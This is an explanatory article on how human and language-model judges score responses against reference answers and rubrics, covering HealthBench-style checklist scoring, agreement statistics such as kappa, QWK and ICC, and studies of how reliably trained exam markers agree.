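# Scoring model responses against reference answers and rubrics, and how reliable the scores are

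## What it means to score a response against a reference answer or a rubric

Scoring a response means assigning a number to work that has no single correct form, such as a student's essay, a summary, or a chatbot's reply to a medical question. A simple program can mark a multiple-choice answer by checking it against the key. But two good essays on the same prompt may not share a sentence, so a grader has to read each one and decide how good it is. Language models increasingly do this grading, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive.

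The *response* is the work to be graded. The *judge* is the human or language model that grades it. A language model prompted or trained to grade is called a model judge. Judges usually grade against a *reference answer*, which experts accept as correct and the judge compares with the response, or a *rubric*, which is a written scoring standard. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from education research, where a rubric consists of a set of criteria and descriptions of levels of performance on them. A *criterion* is one thing to check or rate, such as organisation. A *level* is one step on its scale, such as "clear order, weak transitions". The *gold score* is the score treated as correct when someone checks the judge's work.

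### One answer, three gradings

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a public implementation of a medical benchmark, gives an example in which a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants to start her on insulin, and that she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. A model's reply covers the reasons for insulin, when to check blood sugar, the warning symptoms, how fine modern needles are, and the need to follow the doctor's dosing instructions.

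A judge with a *holistic* rubric reads all this and gives one overall score, perhaps 4 out of 5. With an *analytic* rubric, the judge scores each criterion separately, perhaps 5 for accuracy, 4 for safety, and 3 for communication because the reply deals with the patient's fear in only a few lines. With a checklist, the judge answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply explains why doctors prescribe insulin and whether it addresses the fear of needles. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls such rubrics atomic, since the judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, not how well.

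Analytic and holistic gradings of the same essay can measure different things, so the analytic scores are not always a breakdown of the holistic one. Huynh and colleagues used a well-known collection of school essays that has both kinds of grade. The analytic graders scored "conventions", which the holistic graders had instructions to ignore, while only the holistic rubric mentioned awareness of the audience. A judge could therefore agree closely with one set of grades but not with the other.

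### From school essays to AI benchmarks

Machine scoring of open-ended work began with student essays. In December 1964, Ellis Page's group at the University of Connecticut started Project Essay Grade, which Page described in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967). At least four teachers judged each of 272 high-school essays. A program counted 30 features, such as commas and average word length, and a multiple regression found the weights that best predicted the teachers' ratings. The predictions correlated .71 with the ratings. In 2012, the Hewlett Foundation's Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP) tested nine vendors' software on a similar task, using eight collections of student writing. The resulting claim that machines graded as well as people got wide press coverage and some sharp criticism. Language models later made it possible to grade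 against criteria written in ordinary prose. Chen and colleagues date the shift to explicit criteria to around 2023, with systems such as G-Eval, which scores separate dimensions of quality. Benchmarks with a checklist for every question followed, including OpenAI's HealthBench in 2025.

### Grading as prediction

Page's method was literally a regression, and the framing carries over to any judge, human or model. Call the gold score y. The judge receives an input x, which in the notation of *TRACT* (2025), a method for training model judges, comprises the grading instructions, the rubric and the response. The judge returns a score f(x). The error is f(x) − y, which is positive when the judge is too generous. Squaring the errors and averaging them over all responses gives the mean squared error, and this splits exactly into two parts:

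mean squared error = (mean error)² + variance of the errors

The mean error is the judge's *bias*. A judge with a negative bias is severe, and one with a positive bias is lenient. The variance measures how widely the errors scatter around that mean.

Suppose four responses have gold scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5. Judge A scores them 3, 4, 5 and 6, and judge B scores them 3, 2, 5 and 4. Every score is off by one point, so both judges have a mean squared error of 1. But A's error is all bias, so anyone who knows about it can recover the gold scores by subtracting one point. B's errors have zero bias and a variance of 1, so no constant correction helps. B also puts two pairs of responses in the wrong order.

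*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the parts of the variance using terms from Daniel Kahneman and colleagues. *Level noise* is a judge's consistent leniency or severity, also called bias. *Pattern noise* is a judge's idiosyncratic reaction to particular cases, and *occasion noise* is the change in score when the same judge grades the same case again. Averaging ten gradings by one judge reduces only the occasion noise.

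For model judges, the error that remains after averaging repeated scores can be larger than the random variation between them. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports a typical standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05 when one model judge graded the same outputs ten times, and 0.10 to 0.22 across three different judges. On one metric, Mistral-Large-3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini gave 0.823. They can't both be unbiased, because whatever the true average is, at least one of them misses it by 0.0375 or more.

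A judge can also rank responses well while giving biased scores. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini-3-Flash grade 100 chatbot conversations on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores were 0.170 too high on average, but their rank correlation with the reference scores was 0.81. Whether this makes it a good judge depends on whether the user wants a ranking or the scores themselves, and that choice matters for every agreement statistic.

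Marking the judge's scores simply as right or wrong ignores the size of each error. If the gold score is 5, a 4 is a far better prediction than a 1, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *REAL*, but exact-match marking counts both as wrong. Exact-match marking and squared error also reward different guesses. Suppose the evidence leaves a 40% chance that the gold score is 5, a 30% chance that it is 2 and a 30% chance that it is 1. The answer most likely to be exactly right is 5. The answer with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 2.9, even though it can never be exactly right. Its expected squared error is about 3.1, compared with 7.5 for an answer of 5. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model judge with a reward only for exact matches, its correlation with the gold scores collapsed. Training with a reward based mainly on squared error did better.

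In pairwise grading, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one instead of scoring each. This avoids some of the problems with scales. Judge A, who adds a point to every score, would still pick the right winner every time. Huynh and colleagues note this advantage, but also that the number of comparisons grows quickly (100 responses make 4,950 pairs). The larger limitation is that a comparison shows which response is better but not how good either one is. The better of two replies to the woman with diabetes may still be one that no doctor would want her to read.

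### Where the gold score comes from

All of this assumes that y is already known. In practice, people get y in three different ways, and what "error" means depends on which one they use.

Test builders sometimes set the gold score before any judge sees the response. They might plant a factual mistake in a sound answer, for example. Rao and Callison-Burch did something close to this with 100 conversations. They generated both the conversations and the reference labels synthetically, and included conflicts between criteria, such as replies that are factually wrong but naturally written. In a test like this, the judge errs when it misses a quality that the builders put in, provided that they succeeded in putting it in. A second annotation pass over 50 of the conversations agreed with the labels well but far from perfectly (0.69, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by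 chance), so some of the judge's apparent errors may be flaws in how the test was built.

A reference answer can also determine the grade. One ASAP prompt asked students what obstacles the builders of the Empire State Building faced in letting airships dock there, and the scoring notes listed eight, including flammable gases and violent air currents. If the grade y is the number of listed obstacles that a student names, a judge can be wrong only by miscounting, for example by overlooking a paraphrase or crediting a point that the student never made. A student who names a real obstacle that isn't on the list gets no credit for it in y, and a judge who gives credit for it is marked wrong.

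The remaining source is expert opinion, which ASAP used by having human readers score every response. Error then means disagreement with particular people. Even an ideal judge would show some error, because experts also disagree with each other. By Borgohain and Mariathas's count, physicians split on 22.5% of the graded cases in HealthBench.

Testers also have to combine several readers' scores into one reference score, and Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, shows how much the method can matter. In four of the eight ASAP collections, the gold score was the higher of two readers' scores. In one of the four, the readers averaged 2.31 and 2.35, while the gold score averaged 2.51. Measured against the gold score, the readers were too severe by 0.18 of a point on average, only because the higher score was always used. Software built to predict the higher score could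 gain by rounding up. Shermis and Hamner's study then compared the software with this gold score but the readers with each other. Perelman holds that this invalidates half the results. At the least, it makes an error figure hard to interpret without knowing how the testers arrived at the reference score y.

### From verdicts to a score: HealthBench

With a checklist, the judge never chooses the overall number. It comes out of a formula, and HealthBench is a good place to see how. The benchmark consists of 5,000 health conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. The median conversation has 11, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese clinical benchmark of a similar kind. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, positive for something that the response should contain and negative for a fault. A model judge takes the criteria one at a time and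 decides whether the response meets each. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the formula for one conversation:

score = Σ wⱼzⱼ ÷ Σ wⱼ⁺

Here wⱼ is the point value of criterion j, and zⱼ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator includes only positive point values, so the best possible score is 1. Negative criteria can lower the numerator, so a score below 0 is possible.

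The reply about insulin met every positive criterion and none of the negative ones, for a perfect 22 out of 22. Suppose, though, that it had also invented a test result for the patient:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why insulin is indicated | +5 | yes | +5 |
| Gives instructions for safe monitoring | +7 | yes | +7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 | yes | +6 |
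| Refers dosing to a clinician | +4 | yes | +4 |
| Fabricates clinical information | −8 | yes | −8 |
| Is too technical | −2 | no | 0 |

The score is 14/22, or 0.64. (For a negative criterion "met" is bad news, because it means that the fault is present.)

*ClinConsensus* calls this kind of scoring compensatory because points gained on one criterion make up for points lost on another. A reply that invents nothing, but ignores the fear of needles and is too technical, also earns 14 points (5 + 7 + 4 − 2). Whoever set the point values has in effect judged the two replies equally good, perhaps without ever having compared them.

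Evaluators must also choose how to handle negative scores. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, a company's test of its own medical assistant, describe a case in which a haemophilia patient keeps bleeding after treatment. The assistant earned 7 points for mentioning fluid resuscitation, lost 10 for not directing the user to emergency help, and missed the other 18 points available, so it scored −3 out of 25, or −0.12. Ravichandran and colleagues raise any negative score to zero. Inspect Evals' version keeps negative scores and applies the limits of 0 and 1 only to the final average over all conversations. The average for this reply and the one in the table is 0.32 by the first method and 0.26 by the second, though the verdicts are identical.

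In regression terms, f(x) is the score computed from the model judge's verdicts, and y is the score that physicians' verdicts on the same criteria would give. A wrong verdict changes the score by that criterion's points divided by the total positive points. Overlooking the invented test result produces an error of +0.36, and a wrong verdict on technical language produces an error of 0.09.

### Reliability and validity

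Scores are *reliable* to the extent that they reflect differences between responses and would recur with another judge or another grading, and *valid* to the extent that they measure the intended quality. Page's program shows how scores can be reliable without being valid. One of its 30 features was average word length, which a computer will always calculate the same way for the same essay. It had one of the strongest correlations with the teachers' judgments, at .51, though no teacher was grading word length. Page called such a measure a "prox", an approximation to a "trin", the intrinsic quality that a human judge cares about, such as aptness of word choice. A student who learned of the prox could raise the score by replacing short words with long ones, without improving the essay.

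Perelman makes a stronger form of this argument against the ASAP study, which never defined what it meant by writing ability. Without a definition, the scores cannot be valid measures of writing ability, however closely they agree with anyone's grades.

Making scores more reliable can make them less valid. In 1966 Page had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays on five traits, with eight independent ratings for each essay. The pooled ratings had a reliability of .85 for mechanics and .72 for creativity. Dropping creativity from the rubric would have made the grades more reliable, but they would no longer have measured creativity.

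## Measuring agreement between two sets of scores

Suppose four essays have human scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a scale of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and a model judge gives them 4, 6, 8 and 10. The judge ranks the essays in the same order as the human but scores each one two points higher. Depending on the statistic, their agreement is perfect (1), fairly good (0.77 or 0.71) or worse than chance (−0.23). All these values are correct, but the statistics measure different kinds of agreement, so "agreement of 0.8" means little unless the reader knows which statistic was used.

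### The size of the errors

The simplest measure averages the sizes of the judge's errors, ignoring their direction:

mean absolute error = average of |f(x) − y|

In the example, the mean absolute error is 2 and the mean squared error is 4. Squaring gives large errors more weight. Three exact matches and one error of 8 points would also have a mean absolute error of 2, but a mean squared error of 16. Neither statistic shows the direction of the errors, so a report should also give the mean error, which is +2 in the example.

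*BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), shows why one of these figures alone can mislead. The paper compares a model judge's grades with the average of three human reviewers' grades on 45 exam solutions. The judge's mean error was only −0.01 on a 100-point scale because its generous and severe grades cancelled out, but its mean absolute error was 10.8 points. An error of that size hardly matters for telling an excellent solution from a hopeless one, but it could fail a solution worth 55, since the pass mark is 50.

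### Correlation

Correlation measures whether high scores from one grader go with high scores from the other. Pearson's r is

r = cov(f, y) ÷ (SD of f × SD of y)

where cov is the covariance and SD the standard deviation. It equals 1 whenever a rising straight line maps one set of scores onto the other. In the example, "subtract 2" is such a line. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order matters. If the judge had given 3, 4, 5 and 10 instead (ignoring the fixed levels for a moment), ρ would still be 1 but r would fall to 0.91.

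Kendall's τ is calculated from pairs of responses. Without ties, it is the number of pairs that both graders put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. The four essays here make six pairs, all in the same order, so τ is 1. If the judge swapped its scores for the two best essays, τ would be (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, while ρ would be 0.80. The lower τ would not mean worse agreement, because both values would describe the same rankings. Rubric scales produce many ties, and a version called τ-b adjusts the denominator for them.

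Correlation therefore suits a user who wants a ranking, not one who needs the scores themselves.

### Kappa and its weights

Two graders who hand out scores at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of identical scores and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each level. A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and a κ of 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In the example, pₒ is 0. The human and the judge each give a quarter of the essays a 4, a quarter a 6 and a quarter an 8, so by chance they would match on 3 × (¼ × ¼) = 0.19 of the essays. κ is therefore −0.23.

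This is a harsh verdict on a judge that gets the order exactly right, but plain κ, like exact-match marking, ignores the size of each error. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The usual choice for rubric scores is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which is easiest to understand as a ratio of squared differences:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the paired scores) ÷ (average squared difference when every human score meets every judge score)

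The paired scores differ by 2, so the numerator is 4. The sixteen possible pairings of a human score with a judge score have an average squared difference of 14. QWK is 1 − 4/14, or 0.71. Multiplying out the squares gives an equivalent formula:

QWK = 2 cov(f, y) ÷ (variance of f + variance of y + (mean error)²)

QWK equals Pearson's r when the two graders' scores have the same mean and the same variance. A severe or lenient judge lowers QWK through the last term, and a judge who uses too much or too little of the scale lowers it through the variances.

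With linear weights, where the penalty grows with the distance rather than its square, the same four pairs give 0.33. The choice of weights alone moves the result from −0.23 to 0.71. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of AI governance methods, reports a case in which two raters placed seven items on a four-point scale, agreeing on five and differing by one step on two. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. On a widely used scale of verbal labels, weighting moves the result from "moderate" to "substantial". The study had committed to quadratic weights before anyone compared the ratings, but with only seven items, one changed rating would have moved the figure by about 0.13.

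### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Krippendorff's alpha (α) has the same form as the ratio above, 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement, but gets the expected disagreement by pooling all graders' scores. It works with any number of graders, with missing scores, and with different measures of distance. In the example, α is 0.71 with squared differences.

α can be high on fine scales even when exact agreement is not. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, three model judges scored 300 items from 1 to 5. Their scores were identical 59% of the time and within one point 92% of the time, and α was 0.82.

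The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between responses. It has several versions. ICC(2,1) assumes that every judge scores every response, treats the judges as a sample from a larger pool, and describes the score of a single judge:

ICC(2,1) = σ²(responses) ÷ (σ²(responses) + σ²(judges) + σ²(residual))

The judge term captures level noise, and the residual captures pattern and occasion noise. In the example, the three terms are 6.67, 2 and 0, so the ICC is 6.67/8.67 = 0.77. It exceeds the QWK of 0.71 only because the ICC formula estimates variance by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. With 100 essays in the same pattern, the ICC would be 0.72.

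An ICC is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used. A "consistency" version leaves out the judge term and would be 1 here, like the correlation. ICC(2,k) measures the reliability of the average of k judges' scores, so it divides the judge and residual terms by k. Nagl and colleagues report an ICC(2,k) of 0.84 for their human reviewers. With three reviews per solution, that would correspond to about 0.64 for a single reviewer.

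### Yes-or-no verdicts

Checklist rubrics produce yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores, which makes many of the statistics above identical. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, prove that Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ-b all equal the same number when both graders give such verdicts. This number is also called the phi coefficient or the Matthews correlation coefficient, so a paper that reports all five provides no more evidence than one that reports any single one of them.

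Cohen's κ is never further from zero than phi, and the two are equal when the judge says yes as often as the human does. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's examples, the judge and the human grade the same 100 items. Both say yes to 40 and no to 30, the judge rejects 10 that the human accepts, and it accepts 20 that the human rejects. Accuracy is 0.70, phi is 0.408 and κ is 0.400. Phi and κ are close because the judge says yes only slightly more often than the human, 60 times against 50.

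Swapping the 10 and the 20 would turn a lenient judge into a severe one but leave accuracy, phi and κ unchanged. On a medical checklist, for example, these statistics don't show whether a judge tends to overlook invented test results or to report them where there are none. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend publishing all four counts, or at least *precision* (the share of the judge's yeses that are right) and *recall* (the share of true yeses that the judge finds).

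When the judge may answer "cannot assess", the way abstentions are counted can change the measured agreement without changing a single verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch give a table of 100 cases in which the human and the judge each abstain 20 times. Leaving out every case with an abstention gives 71% agreement and a κ of 0.42. Counting abstentions as "no" gives 70% and 0.39, and keeping them as a third category gives 60% and 0.37. They also surveyed 24 papers on model judges and found that authors almost never reported their handling of abstentions as a deliberate choice.

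Pooling different kinds of judgments can also hide differences in agreement. *KoAGE* (2026), a test of how well models handle new Korean words, reports that its judge agreed with a human expert on 81.3% of 150 judgments, with a κ of 0.72. But κ was 0.85 for answers based on the word alone and 0.57 for definitions based on its usage, so the pooled figure overstates agreement on the usage-based definitions.

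### When nearly every response gets the same grade

Kappa can be very low even when raters usually agree, if one label dominates. *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract and summarise legal issues from Italian tax-court decisions. Two experts in tax law rated the form of 28 summaries from 1 to 5. They gave the same rating 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, but kappa was −0.11, which is worse than chance.

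Only one pattern of ratings fits the published averages of 4.86 and 4.93. Both experts gave a 5 to 22 of the 28 summaries. The first expert gave a 4 to four of the other six and the second gave a 4 to the remaining two, so they never gave a 4 to the same summary. Since the first expert gave 24 summaries a 5 and the second gave 26 a 5, they would agree on 81% of the summaries by chance alone, slightly more than the 79% observed.

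Piccioli and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC2, which was 0.98 on the same ratings. AC2 and its unweighted version, AC1, have the same form as kappa but a different term for chance agreement. According to *ragR* (2026), a software package for evaluating AI question answering, this term shrinks as one category comes to dominate, so AC1 stays close to raw agreement. With quadratic weights on a five-point scale, a one-point difference also counts as 94% agreement. Two experts who never differ by more than a point will almost always get a high AC2.

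The experts clearly agree that the summaries are well written, as AC2 shows. A kappa near zero is also a fair description, because these ratings show no sign that the experts agree on which summaries are weaker. Six disagreements are too few to establish whether they can. The same two experts had a QWK of 0.74 on the quality of the legal language, where the ratings varied more and so gave a better test of this.

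Kappa is often low even when raters agree on nearly every item. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether a step of legal reasoning occurred, but kappa was only 0.14. When both graders give one label to every response, kappa is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which its raters agreed about all 14 models. In such cases, Rao and Callison-Burch advise giving the counts and marking kappa as not available, because a zero looks like disagreement.

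A large gap between raw agreement and kappa can also arise when the two are calculated on different sets of comparisons. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model judges on MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons between chatbot replies. They report agreement of about 85% and a kappa of about 0.48, and attribute the gap to the chance correction. But their agreement figure leaves out comparisons that the human called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Chance agreement would have to be about 0.71 for the correction alone to reduce 0.85 to 0.48. It would be only about 0.33 with the balanced mix of wins, losses and ties that they describe, so most of the gap probably comes from the different treatment of ties.

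### High agreement, missed faults

Raw agreement has the opposite weakness. If 95% of responses are fine, a judge that approves everything is right 95% of the time but identifies none of the bad ones.

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied an English set of 348 minimal pairs, each with about 20 human judgments. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one meant to be acceptable and the other not. Benchmark builders need to find the pairs whose intended answer native speakers reject, and this set had 19 of them. Tang and Qu asked three language models to pick the better sentence and compared them with panels of one, three and five people, scoring both against the remaining human judges.

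| Who checks the pairs | Agreement with the human majority | Share of rejected pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.869 | 0.47 |
| Five people | 0.934 | 0.44 |
| Language models, picking a sentence | 0.937–0.953 | 0.09–0.20 |

Every model scores higher on agreement than a panel of five people, but finds a much smaller share of the bad pairs than a single person does. A checker that always accepted the intended answer would find no bad pairs, yet it would agree with the majority on about 94.5% of all pairs.

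The single person isn't a good checker either, since only 16% of the pairs that person flagged were really bad. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 19 bad pairs. On a larger Quebec French set with 112 bad pairs, the models found 38% to 46% of them and one person found 50%, a much smaller gap. When the models rated each sentence separately instead of choosing, they found more bad pairs in both languages but also flagged many good ones. The agreement figures don't show any of these results.

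### The same judge on different responses

Kappa, α, the ICC and correlation all compare error with the variation between responses. They can therefore change when the responses change, even if the judge doesn't. This is called *range restriction*. Here is the judge who always adds two points, grading three different sets of essays:

| Human scores | Judge's scores | Mean absolute error | Pearson's r | QWK | ICC(2,1) |
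|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8, 8 | 4, 4, 10, 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 4, 4, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 8, 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Correlation stays at 1 only because this judge's error is constant. A judge whose errors alternate between +2 and −2 has a correlation with the human of 0.60 on the middle set of essays and 0.45 on the narrow set.

*Optimizing Reliability of Real-Time Sonographic Examination and Scoring of Joint Synovitis*, a study of ultrasound scores in arthritis, warns that two intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) can differ merely because patients vary more in one group than in the other. For the same reason, a model judge's ICC of 0.8 on answers from very weak and very strong models does not carry over to a comparison of five strong ones. The judge may make the same errors there, but the differences it has to detect are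 much smaller.

### Reliability without gold scores: Zhu's experiment

Gold scores are expensive, but educational testing offers several statistics that don't need them and take only a single round of grading. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tests whether three of these statistics give any information about the judge.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each question with its own checklist of ten elements. Every answer contained a random selection of the elements, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. To make the task harder, Zhu often replaced a missing element with a distractor, a sentence on the same subtopic with different content. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each element was present. Its output for 30 answers could not be read as ten clean verdicts, which left 180 answers.

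The best known of the three statistics is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, a measure of *internal consistency*. It shows how strongly the elements of a checklist go together, so that a response with one element tends to have the others:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) ÷ s²)

K is the number of elements, pⱼ is the share of responses with element j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. If the elements are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the separate variances pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), and KR-20 is about 0. If the elements tend to occur together, the totals vary more and KR-20 rises. For Zhu's gold verdicts, the separate variances add up to about 2.47 and the variance of the totals is about 4.67, which gives a KR-20 of 0.523.

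KR-20 was 0.522 on the judge's verdicts and the same on the gold verdicts, which contain no errors. The value reflects how Zhu put the answers together, so it is not evidence that the judge was unreliable.

The match to two decimals was partly luck, because a judge's errors can either lower KR-20 or raise it. The judge was wrong on 4.72% of verdicts. If its errors had occurred at random at the measured rates, KR-20 would have dropped to about 0.47. Instead, they clustered within particular answers and questions, which made the elements look more related and raised KR-20 again.

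Zhu then simulated a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% and changed only the answers. KR-20 averaged 0.01 when every answer had the same 50% chance of containing each element, and 0.68 when that chance ranged from 10% for the weakest answer to 90% for the strongest. A judge with twice the error rate of another could get nearly the same coefficient (0.457 against 0.451) if the answers it scored were more varied. Range restriction therefore affects KR-20 too, although many readers would take the coefficient for a property of the judge.

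The *dependability index*, Φ(λ), takes a pass mark λ into account. It is the average squared distance of the responses' underlying scores from the pass mark, divided by the same average for their observed scores. It runs from 0 to 1, but it is not the probability of a correct pass-or-fail decision. With a pass mark of five elements, the judge's decisions matched gold 92.8% of the time, while Φ(λ) was 0.60. For the gold verdicts, which are error-free, the index was even lower, at 0.54. The judge's leniency probably explains the difference, because it moved the average score further from the pass mark, which raises the index.

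*Livingston–Lewis accuracy* is a probability. It treats the ten elements as a sample from a larger set of possible elements and estimates how often the pass-or-fail result would match the one the response deserves on the whole set. At the same pass mark, it was 0.81 for the judge and 0.78 for the gold verdicts. The gold verdicts represent a perfect grader, but they still fall short of 1 because ten elements are a limited sample. The statistic is useful to a test designer who wants to know whether a student would also have passed with other questions, but it doesn't measure whether the judge applied the actual ten elements correctly.

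All three fail because, with one judge and one prompt, none of the variation in the data can be attributed to the judge, so its errors can't be separated from the differences between responses and between elements. Where a labelled subset exists, Zhu proposes also computing any such coefficient on the gold verdicts. If these verdicts, which represent a perfect grader, give the same value, the value doesn't describe the judge.

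Two error rates did describe the judge. It was lenient, accepting 10.4% of the elements that were absent from an answer and rejecting only 0.1% of those that were present. For example, it gave an answer about refrigerators credit for an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned. Five of the 130 checklist lines in use accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so those are the lines to rewrite first.

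The error rates are less certain than the argument because they come from one judge and 13 questions. A realistic task would probably produce more errors, since the answers here repeat the checklist's sentences word for word. If each unreadable output counts as a wrong decision, accuracy at the pass mark of five falls from 92.8% to 79.5%.

### Which statistic for which question

Most of the questions below need gold scores. The last three rows, which follow Zhu, do not.

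| Question | Statistic | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| How far off is a typical score? | Mean absolute error, or mean squared error if large misses are costly | Gold scores on the same scale |
| Is the judge too generous or too severe? | Mean error | Gold scores on the same scale |
| Does the judge rank responses as experts do? | Spearman's ρ or Kendall's τ-b | Gold scores or a gold ranking |
| Would a straight-line correction bring the scores into line? | Pearson's r | Gold scores on any numerical scale |
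| Does the judge choose the same level on an ordered scale? | QWK, with exact and within-one agreement | Gold scores on the same levels, and their distribution |
| How much would a score depend on which grader gave it? | ICC(2,1), or Krippendorff's α if some scores are missing | Several graders on the same responses, and the spread of their scores |
| Does the judge reach the right verdict on each criterion? | Cohen's κ and the four counts; AC1 as well if one verdict dominates | Gold verdicts |
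| Does the judge catch rare faults? | Recall and precision for the faults | Gold verdicts that include enough faulty responses |
| Does the judge pass and fail the right responses? | Accuracy at the pass mark, with false-accept and false-reject rates | Gold pass-or-fail decisions |
| Do scores depend on how the prompt is worded? | Variance between wordings | The same responses graded under several wordings |
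| Do the checklist's elements go together? | KR-20 | One round of verdicts |
| Would a pass survive a different sample of elements? | Livingston–Lewis accuracy | One round of verdicts |

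## Collecting human grades and estimating their error

When people assign the gold scores, part of a judge's apparent error may be error in those scores. To estimate how much, an evaluator needs at least two independent grades on some of the responses, from graders who have practised with the rubric.

### Training graders and checking their work

England's exam boards do this on a very large scale. For *Marking consistency studies*, a report for the exam regulator Ofqual, Holmes, Morin and colleagues gave examiners a short version of the boards' usual training. Where practice scripts (students' completed papers) were available, the examiners first reviewed a set with the agreed marks attached, then marked a further set themselves. The principal examiner, who is in charge of the exam paper, compared their marks with the agreed ones and discussed any differences before letting them start the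 main task.

Boards keep checking examiners after that. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira describe how senior examiners mark some answers in advance, and the board mixes these *seeds* into each examiner's work, where they typically make up about 5% of the answers. Examiners don't know which answers are seeds. If an examiner's marks differ too much from the agreed ones, the examiner may get guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking. The same routine would work for physicians grading chatbot replies.

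Some boards also have two examiners mark a sample of long answers. Neither sees the other's mark, since a second examiner who knew the first mark might mark closer to it. Boards then choose the final mark in different ways. One rule is to take the higher mark unless the two are too far apart, which makes the result lenient, as with the ASAP gold scores. Another is to have a senior examiner mark second and use that examiner's mark.

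Averaging avoids the leniency and cancels some of each grader's random error. Adjudication, in which a third grader settles the difference, is better when one grader has made a mistake. If one grader gives an essay 8 and another gives it 2 after missing the second page, the average of 5 is a poor gold score. With either method, the evaluator should keep the original grades, because the final score alone is not enough to estimate the graders' error.

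### How much trained examiners still differ

Holmes and colleagues recruited a team of about eight examiners for each of 23 exam papers, and everyone on a team marked the same 100 scripts. The table shows how far the examiners' marks were from the principal examiner's on six of the papers, as a percentage of the maximum mark. GCSEs are exams for 16-year-olds, and AS and A levels come one and two years later.

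| Paper (exam board) | Mean difference | Standard deviation of the differences |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics GCSE (Pearson) | −0.5 | 1.8 |
| Biology GCSE (AQA) | +0.7 | 4.2 |
| Economics A level (AQA) | +0.6 | 7.6 |
| History AS (OCR) | +11.2 | 10.2 |
| History AS (AQA) | +2.2 | 14.8 |
| English literature AS (AQA) | +4.0 | 15.8 |

Examiners marking a 100-mark literature paper often differed by 15 marks, even though they had been trained and had marked the same paper the summer before.

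The OCR history paper shows the danger of relying on one expert for the gold score. The examiners as a group were more lenient than the principal examiner by 11.2% of the marks. They may all have been too generous or, as Holmes and colleagues point out, the principal examiner's standard may have drifted in the eight months since the live exam. Seniority made little difference in general. Team leaders' marks differed from the principal examiner's by 6.6% on average, compared with 7.4% for ordinary examiners, and both groups were equally lenient.

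These figures leave out some of the worst disagreements. After the marking, principal examiners rated their teams, and the study dropped the 24 of 173 examiners rated "problematic", 21 of them from English papers. The principal examiners based these ratings on comparisons with their own marks, so some of the 24 may just have held a different view of what makes a good essay.

The error estimate also depends on which responses are graded. For the 15 papers with both kinds of data, the standard deviation averaged 7.1% in this study and 5.2% in the boards' own seed data. Holmes and colleagues say this is probably because examiners had less at stake in the study and because boards avoid ambiguous answers when they choose seeds. An evaluator who builds a gold set from clear cases will probably overestimate the graders' reliability in the same way, so a random sample is safer.

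Rhead and colleagues used 16.4 million marks from live monitoring to work out how such differences affect students' grades. A student's estimated probability of getting the grade that the senior examiners' marks would have given ranged from 0.96 for one mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The probability of being within one grade was above 0.95 for every qualification.

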